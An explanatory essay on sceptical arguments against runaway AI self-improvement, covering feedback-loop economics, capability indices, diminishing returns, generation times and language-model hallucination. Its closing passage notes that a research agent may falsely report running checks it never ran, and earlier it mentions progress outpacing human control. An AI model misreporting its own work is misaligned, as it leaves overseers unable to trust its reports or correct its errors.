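# Sceptical arguments against runaway AI self-improvement

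## What is runaway self-improvement, and what do sceptics deny?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the work of producing better AI systems, which then do that work better. AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models, so some version of the process exists. The dispute is about where it leads. Some researchers expect runaway self-improvement, in which progress keeps getting faster without extra people or computers and carries AI far past human ability in a short time, perhaps too quickly for anyone to keep control. Sceptics think something will prevent this, though they disagree about what.

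### Good's argument

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", a remark that Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, places at the start of this line of thought. The version people still argue about comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing. The argument of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, runs as follows:

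1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, since the third nearly follows from the definition. Sceptics attack the move from step 3 to step 4. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, that successor designs one 5 per cent better, the next improvement is 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one and the chain never ends, yet the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent. An explosion requires that the improvements not shrink or slow down, and Good gives no reason in that passage to expect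 this.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), a group of economists and AI researchers, make the same objection in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They quote Good as someone who thinks fully automating AI research is enough to cause an explosion, and reply that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds back self-improvement.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay written when AI could do only routine coding, gives the example of a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets. The company pays $5 million for a process that is 3 per cent more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the company needs more than 16 years to recover its money. Research raises profits and profits pay for research, but growth doesn't run away because each dollar put in returns too little. A widget company has to hire its researchers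 at the market wage, though, whereas an AI lab's product might itself be a cheap researcher. The example therefore shows that a feedback loop can be too weak to explode, but not how strong the loop in AI research is.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. Developers build it in two stages. In pretraining, they run enormous quantities of text and other data through a neural network, a program with a vast number of adjustable numerical settings, and adjust those settings so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The resulting model has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. Post-training turns it into one that follows instructions and solves problems. An especially important method now is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program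 can check, and training makes it more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct answers. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this method with much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics.

Neither stage has a settled recipe. Researchers test changes to the network's design, the mix of data or the training procedure, mostly in runs smaller than the final one, and then have to get the successful changes to work together. These experiments use a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs the other 10 per cent.

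A lab can therefore get a better model by using more chips, better methods or better data. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, meaning that a given level of capability takes less training compute. According to figures from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. AI can work on methods and data inside the lab, but it cannot produce chips there, because they are made in factories. Much of the sceptical case starts from this difference.

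Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides AI development into engineering (writing the code, running the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run and interpreting the results). In engineering, Claude, the company's model, can work out how to solve a loosely described problem. In research, it matches or beats skilled people at running well-specified experiments. In one of its standard tests, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But Anthropic chooses the goal and the measure of success in that test, and it reports that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose goals itself. According to Fortune's *What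 is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), by September 2026 Claude was leading 26 per cent of the company's model research and development, meaning that it completed most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

People who argue about whether AI progress is speeding up need a way to measure it over several years. Single benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) don't work well for this because models soon score near 100 per cent, and their scores no longer distinguish them. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks (41, according to its *Overview*) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

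The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model $m$ gets a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ gets a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as

$$\text{performance}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The benchmark's slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. Going from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 13 index points on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and about 35 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published scores. Because overlapping results link the easy tests to the hard ones, Epoch can place a model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same scale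 even if they share no test.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. The original GPT-4, which Epoch puts at about 126, got 92 per cent on grade-school word problems and 1 per cent on a mock mathematics competition paper. GPT-5 got 87 per cent on the competition paper and 25 per cent on much harder research-style problems. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with 161.

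Developers can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, which inflates the index, and the index omits any ability that no benchmark tests. Equal gains on the index also need not mean equal gains on other measures. When Epoch launched it, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of task that a model could complete.

### Four different things

AI companies do not agree on what "recursive self-improvement" means. Some use it for any contribution AI makes to improving models, while others use it only for a fully autonomous process. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by defining four narrower terms.

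A *feedback loop* exists when a system's output later becomes one of its inputs. Most technologies have one, and it doesn't require a machine that can replace a researcher. Engineers use software running on today's chips to design better ones. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told Fortune that AI developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

*Automated research* (economists call it "R&D automatability") is possible once AI can, on its own, make technical improvements at least as good as human researchers' at the same cost. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Clark also expects the pace to pick up, but one could accept his forecast about automation and reject this further claim.

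*Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities, without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. Today's fast progress could reflect growth in those inputs, since frontier labs have roughly doubled or tripled their staff each year and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. A speed-up could also have other causes. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, before coding agents came into wide use and at about the time labs turned to reinforcement learning. Acceleration is self-sustaining if a lab's progress would still speed up after it stopped hiring and stopped buying chips. Full automation would not guarantee this, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last, and a lab that still needed people for part of the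 work could, in principle, achieve it.

An *intelligence explosion*, in the strict sense, is capability going to infinity in finite time. If the first doubling takes a year, the next six months, the next three and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into two years. No physical process does this for ever, so the strict definition suits certain equations better than any real future. Growth can also accelerate without ever reaching infinity, as when it rises from 50 per cent one year to 60 the next and 70 the year after. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of model-building it is good at, then slows because the other parts hold everything back or because it reaches a ceiling. For example, software that already gets 50 per cent of the possible performance out of a chip can only double that performance. A spurt might still carry AI a long way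 past human ability before it ended, so someone can dismiss the infinite version and still worry about a runaway.

### What sceptics deny

Salvaggio argues that **AI will not be able to do the research** needed to improve itself. He says the recent gains come from training on problems with automatically checkable answers, such as coding problems, and do not imply that models are gaining the other abilities they would need, such as noticing that an approach has failed and starting again. He adds that many copies of one model, working only from their own output, converge on the same ideas. Anthropic replies that most progress in AI is incremental work of the kind Claude already does well, and that models may eventually acquire research taste, the judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing, as they have other abilities they once lacked. Events could refute this sceptical position more easily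 than the others, because it would be false if AI systems carried out a strong research programme from start to finish.

**AI will do the research, but progress will not run away.** The philosopher David Thorstad holds this view, as do the novelist Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*. People who hold it can accept every report of AI doing research. They expect each further improvement to take more effort than the last, or expect the self-improvement loop to wait for something that AI cannot supply quickly. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* guesses that full automation might multiply the research workforce by a hundred, but points out that these researchers would still have to wait for chips to test their ideas. It also concedes that much better researchers might learn more from each experiment.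 No argument from first principles can settle whether more and better researchers would make up for the limited supply of chips, because that depends on the quantities involved.

**Progress will speed up, but only in some fields.** Cunningham and colleagues think that self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in the near term in narrow capabilities than in broad ones. The loop needs only the abilities that help to find better algorithms. These tend to be easy to check automatically, as in software, mathematics and games, so they could improve quickly while messier work improves slowly for lack of good training data. But the economists also point out that a system that is very good at improving algorithms might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every field. Narrow acceleration could be dangerous too. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten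 thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks.

### How the argument has moved

In 2011 Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves argued against the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected a "singularity" by 2045. Their central idea was the "complexity brake", the claim that understanding the brain "is getting harder as we learn more" (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). In AI Impacts' reconstruction, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they reason that human-level AI needs software, that creating it requires understanding the brain, copying one or building an equivalent from scratch, and that progress on all three is too slow. AI Impacts fairly objects that a purely qualitative argument cannot show that research will miss a particular date.

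Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied at once that engineers can model systems they do not understand. Events have since gone against Allen on this point, because developers built today's models without waiting for a theory of the brain and understand them only partly. Good had made a similar assumption to Allen's, writing in his abstract that designers of an ultraintelligent machine would first need to know more about the brain or human thought. The suggestion that AI research itself gets harder as it advances survives, and Lambert has revived the complexity brake in that form.

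François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, made a more general argument. In 2012 he wrote that scientific progress stays linear even though the resources going into it grow exponentially. He summarised his 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, as arguing that the idea of such an explosion comes from misunderstanding both intelligence and the behaviour of "recursively self-augmenting systems". Mind Matters (2018) reported that he expected intelligence to keep growing with civilisation and AI, at a linear pace. If science is a self-improving system and has never exploded, AI research may not either. The comparison lends his view some support, but people have always supplied the thinking in science, and their number grows slowly. Automated research would remove that limit, so the historical record is weaker evidence than it looks.

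For years the discussion was hypothetical. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argued that if junior-level coding were holding AI back, the big labs would just hire more junior coders. It advised watching for AI to move up to work such as optimising training algorithms, which it called a necessary but not sufficient condition for a takeoff. Models have since begun to do some of that work, and they now write most of the code at leading labs. By June 2026, as *RSI Is the New AGI* describes, the term "recursive self-improvement" had spread through the industry. OpenAI was reporting "early signs" of it, and the Japanese company Sakana AI had opened a laboratory named after it. Salvaggio and others still doubt that AI can do the research, but more of the argument is now about how much each improvement in AI adds to the next.

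## How strong would the feedback loop have to be?

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate how much each improvement adds to the next. In their model, research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, which makes AI models more capable for the same training compute, and more capable models add to the lab's research effort.

### The threshold

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995:

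$$\dot{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, $\dot{A}$ is how fast it improves, $R$ is research effort and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ is at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a lab needs four times the effort to improve efficiency twice as fast. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the one before.

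The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is the *return to research*. It gives the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when a lab permanently raises its effort by 1 per cent. The model needs two more elasticities (an elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent). One is the response of capability to efficiency, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, and the other is the response of research effort to capability, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$. Progress accelerates by itself if

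$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} > 1$$

The three multiply because they act in sequence. An extra 1 per cent of effort raises efficiency by $\lambda/\beta$ per cent, which raises capability by $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ times that, which raises effort by $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ times that. If the resulting increase in effort is more than 1 per cent, the next round of the loop starts with a larger increase than the last.

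For concreteness, take $\lambda$ and $\beta$ both equal to 1, and suppose that a lab with a fixed staff and a fixed stock of chips needs eight months to double its efficiency. The next doubling takes twice as much work. What happens then depends on how much research effort the better model adds:

- If effort rises by half, the next doubling takes about 11 months and the one after it 14. Progress fizzles out. The product of the three elasticities is about 0.6.
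- If effort doubles, every doubling takes eight months. Growth is exponential, and the product is exactly 1.
- If effort rises two and a half times, the next doublings take 6.4 months, then 5.1, then 4.1. The product is about 1.3, and progress accelerates although nobody has hired anyone or bought a chip.

A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress when people and chips keep arriving from outside. With a product of 0.5, the equations imply that a lab with growing staff and chip stocks will eventually progress twice as fast as it would without the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a closely related threshold by a different route and concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of having crossed it. More money and chips speed up progress on either side of the threshold.

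### Putting numbers in

If efficiency is growing steadily, the return to research equals its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take efficiency to be tripling every year. Staff and computing power at the frontier labs have also grown about threefold a year, which gives a return of about 1.

The economists use the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency. Across many models, the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 4.5 points per doubling. The economists assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency improves a model as much as doubling its training compute. They define capability as the exponential of the index, so each one-point gain raises capability by the same proportion, and the elasticity of capability with respect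 to efficiency is about 6.5.

The threshold for the remaining elasticity is therefore $1/(1 \times 6.5)$, or about 0.15. Gaining one index point takes about 15 per cent more efficiency, and with a return to research of 1, keeping up the pace afterwards takes about 15 per cent more research effort. The loop sustains itself if the better model supplies that effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

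What does a point actually add? Claude Opus 4.8 stands 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies from around that time had not shown that AI sped up engineers at all. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold uplift is

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087$$

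or about 9 per cent per point. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to bring roughly a tenfold uplift. On these figures the product of the three elasticities is a little under 0.6, much like the fizzling lab above.

### How much of this is guesswork

Much of this estimate is uncertain, and it could be too high or too low. The fourfold uplift is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are measured up to Claude Opus 4.8. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported uplifts of between 1.4 and 2, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point. METR's Thomas Kwa, however, infers an individual uplift above twofold from coding agents alone, according to METR's *Notes*. He bases this on standard economic assumptions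 and Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI.

Even an accurate measure of how much AI speeds up engineers would overstate how much it speeds up research, because research also needs chips for experiments. If engineers work four times faster but still have to wait for training runs, the lab as a whole speeds up by less than four times.

The return to research is less certain than its round value suggests. Researchers' estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold a year, for pretraining at small scale, to tenfold a year, for the whole process of making a model. Using tenfold instead of threefold in the formula raises the return to about 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent per point, so a loop delivering 9 per cent would already be self-sustaining. But research effort may also be growing faster than threefold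 a year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold higher.

One problem with the figure of 6.5 is that better algorithms and more compute may not be interchangeable. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would stop helping once a lab stopped enlarging its training runs. But the economists also suggest that this pattern may only reflect what labs were looking for, because they were scaling up and wanted methods that work at scale. A lab with fixed compute might look for different ones.

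Cunningham and colleagues nonetheless expect the 9 per cent to rise. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which was barely useful to anyone, so an average over all 16 points understates the recent gains. If the whole fourfold uplift had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Their calculation also leaves out the revenue that better models earn and that buys more chips and data, which would make the total feedback stronger.

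*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a rival calibration from October 2026, reaches the opposite result. It distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do (capability) from how much research a given amount of compute yields on those tasks (efficiency). The simple loop merges the two. The paper's central estimates satisfy both conditions for an explosion, with returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. But the 95 per cent intervals, 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52 respectively, are far too wide to settle whether the conditions hold. A more robust finding is that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it has the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulated draws.

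The best-documented estimate puts the feedback loop slightly below the threshold, but a defensible change to one input can move it above. We can conclude little more from these numbers than that the loop is probably not strong enough yet.

### Naam's larger gap

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam estimates that the loop is roughly five to ten times too weak even to keep itself going. His chart of the loop's strength cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own figures leave the loop short by less than a factor of two.

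The same model can produce both answers because the result depends heavily on how one converts engineers' faster work into research effort. The 9 per cent figure counts the whole fourfold uplift as extra effort. But AI may speed up only the human part of the work. If people account for about a third of the cost, roughly the share that one 2024 study found for researchers' salaries in the cost of training models, then 9 per cent per point shrinks to 3, and the loop is about five times too weak. If the uplift is also twofold rather than fourfold, which is the top of the range in METR's survey, the loop is more than ten times too weak. Changing these two assumptions is one way to reach Naam's range with the same equations.

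However, counting only a third of the uplift may be too little, because AI can also get more out of the chips by choosing better experiments or making them run faster. How much this helps depends on whether ideas can make up for scarce compute.

Estimating the loop's strength from the last two years also has a more general weakness. AI mostly assisted people in that period, and the effect of a further improvement could jump once models can do the whole job. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects this in an essay quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026). He points to mathematics, where models that could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 later solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. A curve fitted to the models of 2023 and 2024 would have missed that. Patel thinks results in AI research can be checked in the same way as results in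 mathematics, which a sceptic would dispute.

The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, calls himself agnostic and notes that the case rests on many assumptions. Naam says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so. His own range is wide, which is fair given how little anyone outside the labs can measure.

### Ideas get harder to find

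Much of the sceptical case depends on the exponent $\beta$. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, examined research productivity in fields from agriculture to semiconductors and concluded that ideas are getting harder to find. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Sustaining it in 2014 took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

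Ideas seem to be getting harder to find in AI too. In the calibration above, labs needed to triple their research effort each year to keep efficiency growing at a steady rate. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find. According to Smith, they looked at AI research spending and found that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last.

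David Thorstad uses diminishing returns to research as a main argument against the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become far more intelligent than people. He argues that if each improvement takes more research than the last, it would be surprising for growth to stay at a constant rate for long, and the claim that the rate will keep rising needs strong evidence. He adds that a process with many parts can go only as fast as its slowest part, that physical limits will stop the growth of computing power, and that enormous gains in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance.

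Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) published an earlier version of the point about performance on its blog, using chess as the model. If a machine improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, then a machine with an intelligence of a million, in whatever units, improves only twice as fast as one with an intelligence of a thousand. Under this assumption, intelligence over time $T$ grows like $T \log T$, barely faster than a straight line.

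These arguments count against Good's certainty, but they weaken the modern version of the claim less, and Moore's law illustrates why.

Transistor counts doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, rising more than a millionfold while research effort rose 18-fold. Measured as a ratio of growth rates, the return to research was about 5, even though ideas were getting harder to find the whole time. The extra effort in chip research came from hiring people, whereas in AI part of the result comes back as research effort. The threshold of 1 already accounts for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, through $\beta$, so showing that the loop falls short requires an estimate of how large that difficulty is, not just evidence that it exists.

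Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson weigh the feedback from automated researchers against diminishing returns in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report from Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. They conclude that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Later estimates have not shown that it will, but Thorstad's evidence from other industries does not rule it out.

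The chess argument depends on the units used to measure playing strength. Ratings are logarithmic, so 400 extra points multiply the odds of winning by ten. A program whose rating rises linearly is therefore improving exponentially when measured by its odds of winning. The product of elasticities does not depend on the units, because a change of units that raises one of the two elasticities involving capability lowers the other by the same factor. Physical limits guarantee that growth stops at some level, but that level could be far above human ability.

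### More agents, more waste

Nathan Lambert's objection concerns $\lambda$, the exponent for duplicated work. Lambert accepts that models will become central to AI development and that they are getting much better at each narrow task involved. But he expects "lossy self-improvement", in which friction erodes the gains. He thinks the loss and repetition increase as a lab applies more compute and agents to a problem.

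This matters because a lab can strengthen the loop without making its models any smarter. If better algorithms halve the computation needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. The number of researchers then rises in step with efficiency, and Jones's equation becomes

$$\dot{A} \propto A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

Growth accelerates when $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.6. With $\lambda$ at 0.8, a hundred times as many agents do about 40 times as much research, and the loop accelerates. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, they do only ten times as much, and the loop slows down. Lambert's friction could therefore prevent a runaway without being total.

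METR has some evidence for the sceptical view. It asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that human programmers compete to train fastest. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first. Their progress then roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while people kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) also doubts that large swarms of agents will bring dramatic gains.

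The NanoGPT curve comes from a single run on a single task, though, and it shows what happens when a lab uses more of the same model. A better model may find improvements that the current one can't. Lambert's argument is strong against the idea that a million copies of today's AI would make rapid progress, but weaker against a loop in which the copies themselves improve.

### How long each round takes

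Equations like Jones's assume that AI improves continuously and that each gain immediately contributes to further improvement. But labs have to design, train and test a model before it can help with the next one. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this delay, which he calls the generation time, determines whether growth can reach infinity in finite time.

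Suppose capability starts at 10, and each generation takes a year and squares it. After five years capability is $10^{32}$, and it stays finite at every later date. Now suppose each generation adds only 1 to capability, but the first takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3 and so on. Infinitely many generations fit into two years, so capability passes every finite level by then, even though each improvement is much smaller than in the first case.

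Shrinking is not enough by itself. The generation time has to shrink fast enough for the total time of infinitely many generations to be finite:

| Time per generation | Generations completed in two years | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| Always 12 months | 2 | 5 |
| 12 months divided by the generation's number (12, 6, 4, 3 …) | 3 | 82 |
| Halving each time (12, 6, 3, 1.5 …) | infinitely many | – |
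| Halving, but never below one month | 5 | 41 |

Ord proves that capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Meeting one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other.

He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI can rewrite its own scaffold (the software that surrounds a model and feeds it tasks) in seconds, but the gains are limited while the model stays the same. Designing a better pretraining run takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades. He finds it more plausible that progress begins at the exponential rate human researchers can manage, accelerates as AI shortens each generation, settles into faster exponential growth when the generation time reaches its minimum, and finally levels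 off.

This also limits what anyone can learn from the elasticities. In Jones's equation with constant exponents, any product above 1 leads to infinity. Ord shows that this result follows from the equation's form, and that without strong assumptions about that form, measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and recommends that labs also report their generation times.

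His result rules out the literal singularity much more convincingly than it rules out a runaway. If each generation improves capability by 10 per cent and the floor is one month, capability more than triples every year. AI could also make research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve. Labs would then make a decade of human-paced progress every year, which Ord considers potentially dangerous in itself.

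## Do hallucination and other unpredictable errors rule out autonomous research?

The estimates above treat AI as extra research effort for a lab, which makes sense only if the AI's work is reliable without a person correcting it. Sceptics doubt that it is, because language models confidently state falsehoods and nobody can reliably predict when. A research project has hundreds of steps that build on one another, so if one mistake is enough to ruin the result, even a small error rate would stop AI from finishing a long project alone.

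### Why models make things up

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as true) to both stages of training. The researchers, most of them at OpenAI, asked the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

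One might expect a model that has read only true statements to write only true statements. But the model also has to write sentences it has never read, and for those it needs some way of telling true from false. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing writing with sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training data and half plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can sort the pile by accepting a statement if its probability under the model is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible falsehoods. The paper proves that

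$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of falsehoods in what the model writes, $\text{err}_{\text{sort}}$ is the share of the pile it sorts wrongly, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures poor calibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts with how often those statements occur in the data.

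If the model accepts a falsehood, it gives it a fairly high probability and will sometimes write it. If it rejects a truth, it gives it too little probability, and when $\delta$ is small, the missing probability must have gone to other statements below the threshold, most of which are false. Both kinds of sorting mistake therefore lead the model to write falsehoods. The factor of 2 appears because each kind concerns only half of the statements being sorted.

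Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small, because a badly calibrated model could improve its training score just by scaling some probabilities up or down. For birthdays, the middle term is also small, since there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. A pretrained model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will therefore get many of them wrong.

How many factual errors a model makes depends on how often each fact occurs in the training data. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that it has not seen. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such facts should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in training. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. The number of facts seen once indicates how many the data missed altogether, much as a naturalist who has seen many species only once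 can expect to find more. This estimate comes from Turing, and I. J. Good published it in 1953.

These results are less relevant to research than they may seem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* states that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have had only pretraining. A program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 framework behind the birthday result defines a "fact" as whatever the source documents can contain. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, so a correct new discovery would count as a hallucination. The theorem explains why models invent birthdays, but it doesn't establish whether they can recognise a good new idea.

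Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues think it often does the opposite, because the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing. Under ordinary marking, a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. Any guess with some chance of being right then beats admitting ignorance. They propose to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and to tell the model so. If the model has probability $p$ of being right, a guess pays on average when

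$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. Suppose the model is 60 per cent sure. With no penalty, guessing earns 0.6 points on average. With $t$ at 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and guessing still earns 0.2. With $t$ at 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and guessing loses 0.6. With $t$ at 0.9 the penalty is 9 points and the average loss is 3.

A study of ten popular benchmarks found that nine, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software, mark answers only as right or wrong. They give no credit for "I don't know", which rewards guessing. Developers can change the marking, so this cause of hallucination is easier to remove than the gaps in the training data.

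### How often the newest models do it

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that penalises wrong answers, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Models answer 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, such as law, medicine and programming, without looking anything up. They are instructed to answer only if they are confident. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right.

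The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not get right:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{unanswered}}$$

A model could therefore have a high hallucination rate and still make few mistakes. Figures in the table that were not published are calculated from those that were. The last row comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which no longer includes the questions that had become too easy.

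| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort (2026) | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude 4.1 Opus, although it gives far fewer wrong answers on a harder set of questions. It has much more knowledge, but when it lacks the answer, it still gives a wrong one more than half the time. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have much lower hallucination rates of 4 per cent, so at most 4 per cent of all their answers can be wrong. But a low rate doesn't require much knowledge. The next-lowest, 8 per cent, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a model far too small to store much knowledge.

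Developers can shift this balance in either direction. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. The earlier Mythos Preview was more cautious. On a multilingual test, it answered 12.1 per cent of questions wrongly and replied "Unsure" to 55.2 per cent, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of its system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model).

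Closed-book tests like these overstate the problem for a research agent, which can look things up. Jackson and colleagues reply that a model still needs background knowledge to search well, for example to understand an acronym in the question. But an agent's false reports about its own work, such as a claim that it ran a check when it didn't, are probably a greater danger in autonomous research than forgotten facts, because later steps depend on those reports.

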